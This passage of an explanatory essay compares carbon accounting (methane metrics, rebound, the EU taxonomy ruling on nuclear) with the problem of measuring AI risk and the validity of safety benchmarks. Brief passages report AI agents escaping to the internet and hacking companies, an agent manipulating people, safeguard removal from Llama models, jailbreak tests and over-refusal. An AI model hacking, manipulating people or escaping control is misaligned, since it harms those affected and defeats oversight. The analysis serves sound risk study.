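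Gillenwater and Benchimol also explain why the IPCC publishes three 100-year values for methane. The highest, 29.8, includes the warming from the CO2 that fossil methane turns into when it breaks down. The middle one, 27.9, leaves this out to avoid double counting when an inventory has already recorded that carbon. The lowest, 27.0, is based on the assumption that some of the carbon ends up stored in soil and water, which they consider unrealistic. Choosing between these values changes the result in the example by at most about 12 grams, while switching from 100 years to 20 changes it by 236 grams.

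The choice between 20 and 100 years is a dispute over what to count. Gillenwater and Benchimol call it a matter of policy and ethics, because it weighs near-term warming against warming that later generations will face. People who fear that the climate will pass a tipping point within decades have a reason to prefer 20 years, while those worried about the next century have a reason to prefer 100, since a 20-year scale ignores most of the warming from CO2. The IPCC does not take a side, and *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis* (Collins and Frame, 2021) quotes its position that the best metric depends on the policy goal.

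A newer method called GWP* avoids some of this by treating a steady leak differently from a single release. Methane breaks down after about 12 years, so a steady leak raises the amount in the air for a few decades and then roughly maintains it, whereas CO2 keeps accumulating. In Collins and Frame's example, a new source of one tonne of methane a year counts as 108 tonnes of CO2 a year for the first 20 years and 6.75 tonnes a year after that. With the 100-year factor, it counts as 27 tonnes every year. Both methods give a total of 2,700 tonnes over a century.

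By this method, the leaky gas plant would score about 885 grams per kilowatt-hour in its first 20 years, slightly more than the CO2 from the median coal plant, and about 434 grams after that. The method describes the timing of the warming more accurately, but a government still has to decide how much the timing matters.

The yardstick could try to avoid the choice by measuring something closer to the harm. The IPCC's *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* describes a chain from emissions to trapped heat, then to temperature, and finally to damage. The later steps matter more to people, but each requires another model and makes the result less certain, which is partly why grams of CO2e, measured early in the chain, are precise.

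### Efficient cars and longer drives

When a more efficient machine makes a service cheaper, people tend to use more of that service. Economists call the resulting loss of expected savings the rebound effect.

For example, a driver covers 10,000 kilometres a year in a car that burns 8 litres of petrol per 100 kilometres. The car uses 800 litres a year and emits 1,840 kilograms of CO2. A new car that burns 6 litres per 100 kilometres would be expected to save 460 kilograms a year. But fuel for each trip now costs a quarter less, so the driver takes longer weekend trips, adding 1,000 kilometres a year. The new car then emits 1,518 kilograms, saving only 322. The extra driving has cancelled 138 of the expected 460 kilograms, a rebound of 30 percent.

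At about 13,300 kilometres a year, the new car would not reduce emissions, and beyond that it would increase them. Economists call such an increase backfire, or the Jevons paradox. The driver could also use the money saved on petrol to take a flight, whose emissions would not show up in any study of driving.

Estimates of the rebound effect depend on how many of these responses researchers include. In a 2013 article in *Nature*, Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues put the direct response at 5 to 30 percent of the expected savings, and the total, including effects on the wider economy, at no more than 60 percent. A 2021 review by Paul Brockway, Steve Sorrell and colleagues concluded that economy-wide rebound may cancel more than half of the expected energy savings. By either estimate, an efficient technology could save less than half of what its designers calculated, though neither implies that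 efficiency usually increases energy use.

The shale gas model shows a similar effect. The boom made the average kilowatt-hour 11.5 percent cleaner, but cheaper power increased electricity use by 8 percent. The extra use cancelled about 60 percent of the improvement, so emissions fell by only 4.5 percent. The result is sensitive to how easily the economy can replace other inputs with electricity. If substitution is somewhat harder, use grows by 6 percent and emissions fall by 6.2 percent, while somewhat easier substitution raises use by 10 percent and cuts emissions by 2.7 percent.

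Clean inventions have a rebound effect too. Better solar panels take business away from coal, but they also make the economy more productive, and people spend some of the extra income on things that require fossil fuels. Donald finds that this makes subsidies for clean research a poor substitute for a carbon price.

Surveys of drivers and electricity bills can narrow the dispute over how many tonnes of CO2 the rebound adds, but people also disagree about whether to count the rebound against a technology. The National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001), a review of US government energy research, deliberately left it out. The committee reasoned that a driver who takes an extra trip pays for the petrol and gets a trip worth about the same amount, so the net benefit is close to zero. It expected any costs missing from the price to be small enough to ignore.

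Whether the extra emissions can be ignored depends on the price of carbon. The extra driving in the example emits 138 kilograms of CO2, which does $7 of damage at $51 per tonne, $26 at $190 and $138 at $1,000. It is reasonable to ignore $7 of damage but not $138, which is probably more than the driver paid for the extra petrol. Someone who counts only tonnes would treat every extra kilometre as a loss, even one driven to visit a sick relative.

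### Nuclear power in the EU's green list

Nuclear power has the lowest emissions in the UNECE table, so ranking by carbon alone would put it ahead of wind. But it also produces radioactive waste, can have severe accidents, and uses materials and skills that can help a country build nuclear weapons. Acemoglu and colleagues classify nuclear patents as green and mention the other hazards in a footnote, which is sensible in a study of carbon. The European Union had to consider more than carbon when it decided which investments to call sustainable.

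The EU's taxonomy classifies economic activities to steer private money towards sustainable ones. To qualify, an activity must contribute substantially to at least one environmental objective, such as limiting climate change, without significantly harming any of the others. Low carbon emissions alone are therefore not enough. In 2022 the European Commission added some nuclear and gas projects, despite protests from environmental campaigners and, as SpaceDaily reported, dissent within the Commission.

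It set different kinds of conditions for the two. A new gas plant can qualify if it emits less than 270 grams of CO2e per kilowatt-hour and meets other requirements, so the 50 percent efficient plant in the methane example would fail even without a leak. For new nuclear plants, a central condition is that the country has a plan for a working disposal site for high-level radioactive waste by 2050, which can't be checked by measuring emissions.

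Austria sued to have the rules annulled, with support from Luxembourg. Nine countries, including France, Poland and Finland, supported the Commission. According to NucNet, a nuclear industry news service, Austria objects to nuclear power because of waste, accidents, and the strain reactors put on water supplies as the climate warms.

The EU's General Court dismissed Austria's case in September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Austria’s action against the inclusion of nuclear energy and fossil gas* (2025), a press release on the judgment, the Commission was entitled to treat nuclear power as having almost no greenhouse gas emissions. The judges found that the Commission had taken enough account of accidents and waste and did not have to demand more protection than existing rules require. They considered Austria's arguments about drought too speculative.

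The judges also ruled that the Commission did not have to consider uranium mining and enrichment, sabotage, war, or the risk that civilian technology would help spread nuclear weapons. A life-cycle carbon score includes the emissions from uranium mining, so the EU's legal test was narrower than carbon accounting on this point. Leaving out proliferation in practice gives that risk a weight of zero without showing that it is small.

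The court assessed whether the Commission's judgement was defensible and did not decide for itself whether nuclear power is clean. NucNet quotes the court's finding that Austria had not shown a "manifest error of assessment". Austria could still appeal on points of law, and EREF (2025), an association of renewable energy producers, urged it to do so.

Unlike the argument over shale gas, the argument over nuclear power is almost entirely about what to count. Even if Austria and France could measure a reactor's emissions perfectly, they would still have to decide how much radioactive waste is worth accepting to avoid a tonne of CO2. Engineers can estimate the probability of a reactor accident, but expressing that risk in tonnes of CO2 would require a value judgement that the two governments do not share.

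### Scoring research instead of power plants

Research is the hardest case to settle by counting CO2, because a paper on drilling or turbine blades emits almost nothing itself and its effect on the climate depends on what people later build with it.

In legislation for the 2000 budget, a congressional subcommittee asked whether the Department of Energy's research on fossil fuels and energy efficiency since 1978 had been worth the money. The National Research Council examined 39 programmes. It classified their benefits as economic, environmental or security, and then by how certain they were. "Realized" benefits came from finished technologies that made commercial sense. "Options" were finished technologies that might become useful if conditions changed, such as making liquid fuel from coal if oil became expensive. Everything else counted as "knowledge", including what researchers had learned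 from failed projects.

To calculate a realized benefit, the committee estimated how many units of a product people would install, compared each with the next-best alternative, and subtracted the costs. It then had to estimate what would have happened without the department. It usually assumed that a private company would have developed the same technology five years later, which it called a rough rule of thumb. Nobody can observe when a company would have invented something that already existed, yet the calculated benefit depends heavily on that date. If an invention saves $200 million a year, introducing it five years early is worth $1 billion, and ten years early is worth twice as much.

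The results were good overall but very uneven. The efficiency programmes in the review produced about $30 billion in economic benefits, while the department spent about $7 billion on all its efficiency research. Most of that $30 billion came from three fairly small projects on buildings. Fossil-fuel programmes from 1986 to 2000 returned $7.4 billion on $4.5 billion of spending, but the earlier ones, started in the panic after the oil crises, returned $3.4 billion on $6 billion. The committee valued the environmental benefits of both fields at $64 billion to $90 billion, and a single programme to reduce nitrogen oxides produced much of that value. The National Research Council concluded that nobody could have predicted which projects would pay off so well.

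The committee also found that the department had exaggerated some of its successes. For energy-saving windows, officials had claimed too much of the benefit because they ignored the next-best technology. In most cases the committee found no reliable way to separate the department's contribution from industry's. It wrote that no defensible metric existed for the full range of the programmes' results, and that funding decisions would always require judgement.

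One of the 39 programmes was research on extracting gas from shale in the eastern United States. The committee listed it under both economic and environmental benefits. Roy Long, who worked at the department's energy laboratory, wrote a decade later that people were crediting a $92 million investment in shale research with part of the technology behind the boom. If the shale gas model is right, that research reduced emissions for about a decade and will then increase them for the rest of the century. Even a careful retrospective review could not have shown this in 2001, because the boom had not started.

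Later evaluations tried to judge research in advance. The National Research Council (2005) told the Department of Energy that a new committee was developing methods to estimate the future benefits of the department's programmes. The committee decided to wait before evaluating research on methane hydrates, which are deposits of gas trapped in ice. The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE* (2007) explains that the programme was still in a research phase, and that the method would work better once the programme was closer to a usable technology.

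Part of the contrast between energy and AI therefore comes from comparing a coal plant, which is a deployed technology, with *SuperHF* and *The Expertise Problem*, which are research papers. Someone reading a shale gas paper in 1980 could not have said whether it made the world safer or more dangerous either, and no emission factor would have helped. A fairer comparison would match research on human feedback with research on shale, and a coal plant with an AI system that people already use.

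## Why is there no equivalent of the tonne for AI risk?

A tonne of CO2 works as a yardstick because people can measure it, it does the same harm whoever emits it, tonnes can be added together, more of it is always worse, people can use it to convert between kinds of harm, and they can trace it to a technology. AI risk does not fully meet most of these six conditions, for a different reason in each case.

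### Measuring a catastrophe that has not happened

Suppose each deployment of a powerful new model carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, and a research line halves that to 1 percent. Safer models are easier to sell, so companies also deploy them more often. If the deployments are independent of each other, the total risk over n of them is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − risk per deployment)ⁿ

| | Risk per deployment | Deployments | Total risk |
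|---|---|---|---|
| Without the research | 2% | 5 | 9.6% |
| With the research | 1% | 8 | 7.7% |
| With the research | 1% | 12 | 11.4% |

The research reduces the total risk if it leads to eight deployments and increases it if it leads to twelve. The total stays the same at about ten, because there are twice as many deployments and each carries half the risk.

Anyone can count the deployments that took place, but nobody can observe how many there would have been without the research. Suppose companies made twelve deployments. If they would have made only five without the research, it was dirty. If they would have made seven, the total risk without the research would have been 13.2 percent, so it was clean.

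Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens hardly helps to show whether the research raised the risk. The chance of a catastrophe-free period was about 90 percent without the research, and 89 percent with the research and twelve deployments. Someone who first thought these two risk levels equally likely should, after one such period, put the chance of the lower one at 50.5 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 150 catastrophe-free periods in a row, and the chance of that is about one in four million even at the lower risk level.

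Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident without waiting for one, by measuring how often valves and pumps fail and working out which combinations of failures would be disastrous. AI researchers could try something similar with small failures and test results. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests.

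For now, estimates of AI risk come in words. *Risk Report* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes dangers with phrases such as "low", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. These ratings show that the risk went up, but not by how much.

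Better access to data does not produce a number for AI risk either, whereas two inspectors with the same coal delivery records would get nearly the same tonnage. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used extensive non-public data to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain too.

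### The same tool in different hands

A tonne of CO2 does the same harm whether it comes from Poland or Texas. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that the harm from an AI capability depends on context that the model often lacks. Its example is phishing, in which an attacker emails an employee to trick them into giving up a password. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for a phishing attack or an advertising campaign. The harm comes from how the attacker combines the email with other steps, each of which can be harmless on its own.

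Hacking skill has the same problem on a larger scale. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes how Anthropic found in March 2026 that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. Such a model can find holes in a company's software, which the company could repair or a criminal could exploit.

Harm can be uneven and still be measurable. Analysts can estimate the damage from sulphur dioxide if they know who lives downwind. For an AI tool, they would need to estimate who uses it. Suppose 1,000 defenders use a program that finds software flaws, and each prevents $100,000 of damage, while 10 attackers use it and each does $5 million of damage. The net benefit is $50 million. With 30 attackers, there would be a net loss of $50 million.

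So whether AI research raises or lowers risk depends on the number of attackers, who have good reason to hide. Narayanan and Kapoor note that people know strikingly little about how attackers use AI. They expect AI to favour defenders in cybersecurity, because defenders can search their own systems first, and they suggest measuring the balance between attack and defence in each field instead of offensive capability alone. A few AI outputs, such as step-by-step instructions for making a pandemic virus, are more like CO2 because they would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

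### The first developer and the tenth

A carbon tax can charge the same price for every tonne because every tonne adds about the same amount of warming. Sammet and Wale proposed a similar tax on training AI models. In its simplest version, the tax is a constant multiplied by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by the amount of training data. They set the constant so that the tax would be $1 billion for a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text, their figures for ChatGPT. The tax would be $500 million for a model half that size trained on the same text, and very little for a small program that spots skin cancer.

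James Lester, commenting on the proposal, objected that AI risk does not add up the way harm from motorists does. A thousand motorists do a thousand times as much harm as one, so it makes sense for them to pay a thousand times as much. But the first company to train a new generation of model adds a lot of risk by advancing the frontier, while companies that later train similar or weaker models add less. Once GPT-5 exists, Lester argued, charging $1 billion to train another model as powerful as ChatGPT would not affect the risk of extinction either way.

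Suppose the first company to reach some capability adds 1 percentage point of risk, and each of nine followers adds 0.1. Together they add 1.9 points, but a tax that treated them all like the first would charge for 10. Charging the first company for its full point is not quite right either, because holding back would only have delayed that risk, perhaps by six months, until the runner-up reached the capability.

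Lester suggested taxing only models above some fraction of the size of the current best, with a levy that rises with the excess. The charge for the same training run would then depend on what other companies had already built, whereas a tonne of CO2 does not become less harmful when someone else emits another. Lester also thought a licence might work better than a tax, because a carbon tax suits billions of emitters, while probably fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of building human-level AI first.

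Lester admitted that the objection rests on an intuition that risk depends mainly on a model's size relative to the frontier. The objection is most convincing for the danger of a race between companies. Companies behind the frontier matter more for misuse, because each additional company with a dangerous model is another that thieves can steal from or that may skimp on safeguards.

Probabilities also do not add the way tonnes do. If five deployments each carry an independent 2 percent risk of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 9.6 percent, not 10. Independent risks do add exactly if each probability p is first converted to −ln(1 − p). Each deployment then scores 0.0202, and the total of 0.101 converts back to 9.6 percent.

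The assumption that each deployment's risk is independent is harder to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 thought had about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. AI risk could be similar. If there is a 2 percent chance that all the models share a fatal flaw, and the flaw would appear at the first deployment, then the total risk is 2 percent whether there are five deployments or fifty. Research that halved the chance of such a flaw would be clean no matter how many deployments followed, even with the twelve that made it dirty in the table.

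### When safety research increases the danger

A tonne of CO2 warms the planet no matter who emits it. Some AI researchers argue that the effect of a safety result, by contrast, depends on who gets it and what they do with it. An AI system that reliably obeys its user will also obey a user who wants help building a dangerous AI system. Tools for seeing inside a model help developers find flaws, but also help them build stronger models faster. An AI system that answers truthfully will also give true answers to people with bad intentions.

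These researchers also argue that safety work almost always speeds up AI development. A method that makes a system do what people want makes products built on that system easier to sell, and improves the tools that developers use to build the next one. But even this doesn't make the work dirty, because faster development can sometimes be safer. If advanced AI arrives late, for instance, there may already be a huge stock of computing power that it can suddenly exploit. To judge a result, a researcher would therefore need to model the society that receives it, including companies, governments and criminals.

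Critics reply that some work is likely to reduce risk even without such a model. If the main danger is that nobody knows how to give a powerful system the right goals, then better methods of control reduce risk on average, even if they also speed up AI development and some people abuse them. That position is reasonable, but it already includes a judgement about society, namely that uncontrolled AI is a bigger threat than AI controlled by the wrong people.

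Another suggested exception is public demonstrations of danger, such as showing how to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama models. These can persuade companies and governments to take risks seriously. But if researchers gave the same findings privately to an unscrupulous company, they would mainly be teaching it how to remove safeguards.

Safety research can also cause harm by making a dangerous model look safe enough to release. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed a baby, so a company has to fix this before it can sell any. Companies have the same incentive with more powerful systems, but they will usually accept more risk than the public would, because other people would suffer most of the damage.

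Suppose a company will release a model if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent, while the public would accept only 0.1 percent. The model starts at 5 percent, so the company keeps it in the lab. Safety research lowers the figure to 1.5 percent, and the company releases it. Leaving aside the danger of using the model inside the lab, the research has raised the public's risk from zero to 1.5 percent. Further research then lowers the risk to 0.05 percent, which the public would accept.

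The early research was dirty and the later research was clean, although both made the model safer. But if the company would have released the model at a 5 percent risk, all of the research was clean. Outsiders rarely know what risk a company would accept, and the company may accept more when a competitor is about to release something. Researchers can still classify a safety result as clean or dirty, but only for a stated set of users and companies, and the classification can change when those users or companies change.

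### No exchange rate between harms

Scientists can express methane emissions in tonnes of CO2 equivalent because both gases trap heat. A chatbot that helps a terrorist, a model that escapes its developers' control and a program that replaces a call centre's staff share no such mechanism.

Anthropic's report does not combine the risks it covers into one figure. It treats misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons separately. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), an explanation of the report, notes that the analysis of misalignment is more formal than the other two. The report is about catastrophes, so it does not cover job losses.

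Suppose a new method lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points but puts a million people out of work. With 8 billion people alive, it saves 800,000 lives on average. Many people would accept that trade, and someone who also counts all the future people who would otherwise never exist would give the job losses almost no weight. Someone who thinks AI cannot cause extinction would see the job losses and no benefit. Even if evidence settled whether AI can cause extinction, people could still disagree about how much unborn people should count.

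Economists often put a price on deaths and unemployment, and they could do the same for the harms from AI research. Any set of prices would produce a ranking, but different prices can produce different rankings. Wind ranks ahead of coal at any carbon price above zero, whereas a research line can go from clean to dirty if the price of a lost job rises and the price of a death stays the same.

Reducing one kind of AI risk may increase another. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but would also concentrate power and leave society more exposed to ordinary misuse and failures. Encouraging open models would have the opposite effects. Two governments could agree on these effects and still disagree about which policy is cleaner.

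People don't need an exchange rate between different kinds of harm when a policy helps with all of them, and Narayanan and Kapoor say greater transparency is such a policy. Comparisons within one kind of harm are also easier. A funder doesn't need an exchange rate to choose between two methods of stopping a chatbot from giving out instructions for biological weapons, as long as neither method has much effect on anything else.

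### Tracing an idea

A power plant burns a tonne of coal once, and its records show when, whereas thousands of people can use the same idea at once. Readers of *SuperHF* can apply its training method to a maths tutor or to a model that writes malware, and the researchers who published it have no say in which.

Suppose a dangerous system depends on three papers, all of them necessary. Removing any one would have prevented the harm, so a counterfactual baseline assigns 100 percent of the harm to each paper, or 300 percent in total. Assigning a third to each brings the total to 100 percent, but no longer measures the difference each paper made. If another team was about to publish the same idea as one of these papers, that paper may only have brought the harm forward by a few months.

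Studying citations between AI papers, as Donald did with energy patents, could help. It would show which fields borrow from each other, but not how much danger comes with each citation. It would also miss any ideas that companies use in secret training methods without citing anyone.

Credit for safety is just as hard to assign. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, another METR review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk from misalignment was low, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. A funder who rewarded alignment research for the low rating would have been paying for a result that mostly had other causes.

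Harm is sometimes much easier to trace to finished products. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually link a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

### Steering before anyone knows which path is harmful

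In the growth model of clean and dirty inputs, the government knows from the start which input does the damage. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) drops this assumption. The debate over AI inspired Gans's model, though it applies to any general-purpose technology.

Two paths, A and B, compete for scientists and users. At first, both are equally likely to be harmful, and people learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. Suppose the initial chance is 40 percent. If half of all industries use A and no harm appears, the chance that A is harmful falls to 25 percent. If every industry uses A without harm, it falls to zero. The chance that B is harmful stays at 40 percent because nobody has learned anything about it.

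This leaves little room for steering early. Before any sign of harm, both paths look equally attractive, so there is no basis for favouring either, as Gans wrote in the first version of the paper. At the outset, a planner can do no better than divide scientists equally between the two, and the market in the model does that without intervention.

Evidence that a research path is harmful does not always justify switching to another. Suppose each step along a path adds 10 units of output, and harm, if there is any, subtracts 15 once. Path A is one step along and known to be harmful, so it is worth −5, and a second step would raise it to 5. Path B has not started and has a 40 percent chance of being harmful, so one step would give it an expected value of 4. The planner therefore puts more scientists on A, despite its known harm. If B's chance of being harmful were only 20 percent, its expected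 value would be 7 and it would get more of the scientists. The planner's choice changes when that chance is one in three.

Gans also compares four policies, assuming that governments act only against a path they know to be harmful. A ban on research does worst, followed by a ban on use, then a tax. Liability, which makes users pay for harm after it happens, does at least as well as the tax. The tax can do worse because it pushes people from A towards B, whose possible harm nobody has to pay for. Liability makes the users of both paths consider what might go wrong.

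There is still a historical argument for steering early. In the early years of nuclear power, heavy-water reactors had lower running costs than light-water reactors and were probably safer. But the navy chose light water for submarines, companies invested in the same design for power stations, and the alternatives fell behind. Gans acknowledges that a lead like this makes it costly to switch later, but it is difficult to know which path deserves the early help.

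These results apply less well to catastrophic AI risk. The order of the policies assumes that the harm is moderate. If the harm exceeded 20 units in the example, a path known to be harmful would never be worth using after two steps of progress, and Gans says this strengthens the case for bans. Liability also works less well, because companies in the model cannot pay more than the technology earned, and a large enough catastrophe may leave nobody to sue. Learning about a technology's harms by using it is a bad plan if the first clear sign is a harm that can't be reversed.

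The model also assumes away part of the measurement problem. It counts harm in the same units as economic output and assumes that people recognise harm once it has occurred. A planner for AI would have neither advantage. The analysis applies best to AI in an extension where scientists can detect harm in the lab. This extension gives a reason to be cautious before adopting a technology and to pay for research that reveals dangers, even if nobody can yet say which path is cleaner.

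### Harms that people can already count

Learning by using has worked well for some AI systems. Waymo first tested its driverless taxis with safety drivers, in marked areas of suburban Phoenix with simple roads and sunny weather. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the taxis had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

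The injury crash rate of driverless taxis is a real yardstick, and it shows that some AI harm can be measured. People can count the crashes, trace each one to a car and compare the total with that of human drivers on the same roads. This works because injury crashes are common enough to count over millions of miles, and because a company can survive one and fix the cause. But the rate measures harm from a taxi service, not from the research behind it, and an advance in computer vision that helps a taxi avoid pedestrians might also help a weapon find them.

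More alarming harms have also begun to appear. Yudkowsky and colleagues report that AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet in 2026 and were hacking other companies by July, and that an agent manipulated people in a similar incident at Anthropic. Investigators can count the companies affected and estimate the cost of repairs. These incidents also suggest that loss of control, at least in its milder forms, is not purely hypothetical.

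It is much less clear what each incident adds to the chance of a catastrophe. A successful attack shows that models are more dangerous than people thought, but it can also make another attack less likely. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the incidents. Incident counts also depend on what companies choose to reveal. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards has an entry called *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk* (2026), based on the company's own risk report. That entry would not exist if Anthropic had kept its assessment private, even though the models would have been just as dangerous.

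## Do safety benchmarks give a single measure of safety?

Developers can compare the safety of two models before an incident happens by running both through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most benchmarks measure capability, such as the share of maths problems a model solves. A safety benchmark might measure the share of dangerous requests a model refuses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, so developers have many scores to choose from.

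A single measure of safety would have to pass two tests, which social scientists call convergent and discriminant validity. For convergent validity, different safety benchmarks should rank models in roughly the same order, just as a power plant's fuel records and chimney sensors should give roughly the same emissions. For discriminant validity, that order should differ from a ranking by capability, since otherwise the safety score would add nothing new. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can produce the same score every time and still miss much of what its designers wanted to measure, so repeatable results are not enough.

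### Safety scores that follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues made the first systematic check for overlap between safety benchmarks and capability. They began with a table of 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to have the same average and spread, so that no benchmark would dominate just because its scores varied more.

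They then used principal component analysis to reduce the 12 columns to one capability score per model. The score is the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most. Of the models they listed, Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored lowest, at −7.56.

Finally, they compared the capability ranking with the ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

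correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. For four of the models, the two ranks differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. The correlation ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

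The 12 capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Their first principal component captured 70.8 percent of the variation between models, so one number summarised most of the differences in their scores. If every pair of tests had a correlation of exactly 0.675, the component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or 70 percent. If the tests were uncorrelated, it would capture about 8 percent.

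The safety benchmarks gave very different results. In this table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises moral considerations in everyday situations | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.787 |
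| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike when making decisions | 0.332 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts that try to bypass its safeguards | −0.314 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.499 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.875 |

For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of 0.815. ETHICS and TruthfulQA scores therefore correlate with general capability about as closely as scores on the two maths sections correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability.

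They call the resulting danger safetywashing, which means presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. A company could train a larger model on more data, do no safety work, and truthfully report better scores on ETHICS and TruthfulQA.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be a good one. Larger models may really repeat fewer misconceptions, which helps the people who use them. But someone who already has the capability ranking learns little from the TruthfulQA ranking, and a problem that shrinks as models grow may not need much help from safety researchers. A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

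The negative correlations are a bigger obstacle to a single measure. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, and a wrong answer counts as safe. A model that knows nothing does very well on it, and a model that learns more biology does worse. Capable models tend to look safer on ETHICS, because they are better at recognising moral problems, and more dangerous on WMDP, because they know more that could help a terrorist.

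Even the choice of scoring formula can determine whether a test tracks capability. A well-calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Scores from one formula, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.201 with accuracy on a test of general knowledge. The Brier score, another common formula, also gives credit for being right, and its correlation was 0.955. A researcher could describe a ranking based on either formula as a ranking of models by calibration.

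### Tests that share a label

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked whether tests of the same thing agree. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with the concept its designers said it measured. The labels covered four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as refusal, bias and privacy. They dropped eight benchmarks that could not rank models reliably, then calculated rank correlations between the remaining 48.

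Models' scores were consistently correlated across capability benchmarks with the same label, but often not across safety benchmarks with the same label. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative. On average, the correlation between tests of the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. The gap was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so it is not explained by old, weak models.

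Capability tests also ranked models similarly when they were labeled as testing different skills. A reasoning test and a knowledge test agreed about as closely as two reasoning tests did. This makes reasoning harder to measure separately, but it helps explain how the Epoch Capabilities Index can merge many benchmarks into a single scale of capability.

Some of the disagreement came from how the benchmarks are scored. Some use another AI model to grade free-form answers, while others check for an exact match. Using an AI judge in both benchmarks predicted their agreement better than measuring the same concept did. The race and gender versions of one bias benchmark also agreed with each other far more than two different benchmarks for gender bias did.

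BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score on BBQ agreed more with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. It was nevertheless the only bias measure they found in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

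### Refusing too little and refusing too much

A model can do well on a test of dangerous requests by refusing everything. Researchers therefore also test for over-refusal, which is turning down harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of test in a study of eight safety benchmarks and 192 models.

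They used a method from human exams, which estimates a test-taker's level from the particular questions that they get right:

chance of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's level on whatever the benchmark measures, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates models above that difficulty from models below it. If a is 2, a model one unit above the question's difficulty gives the safe answer 88 percent of the time, and a model one unit below gives it 12 percent of the time.

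This gave each model one level per benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results to find how many underlying quantities, or factors, would account for the differences among them. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, two explained 69 percent, and three explained 77 percent.

By comparison, in the study by Ren and colleagues, one component captured 70.8 percent of the variance across 12 capability tests. The two figures come from different models and somewhat different methods, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. Still, reducing safety to one number lost more than half of the variance between models, compared with less than a third for capability.

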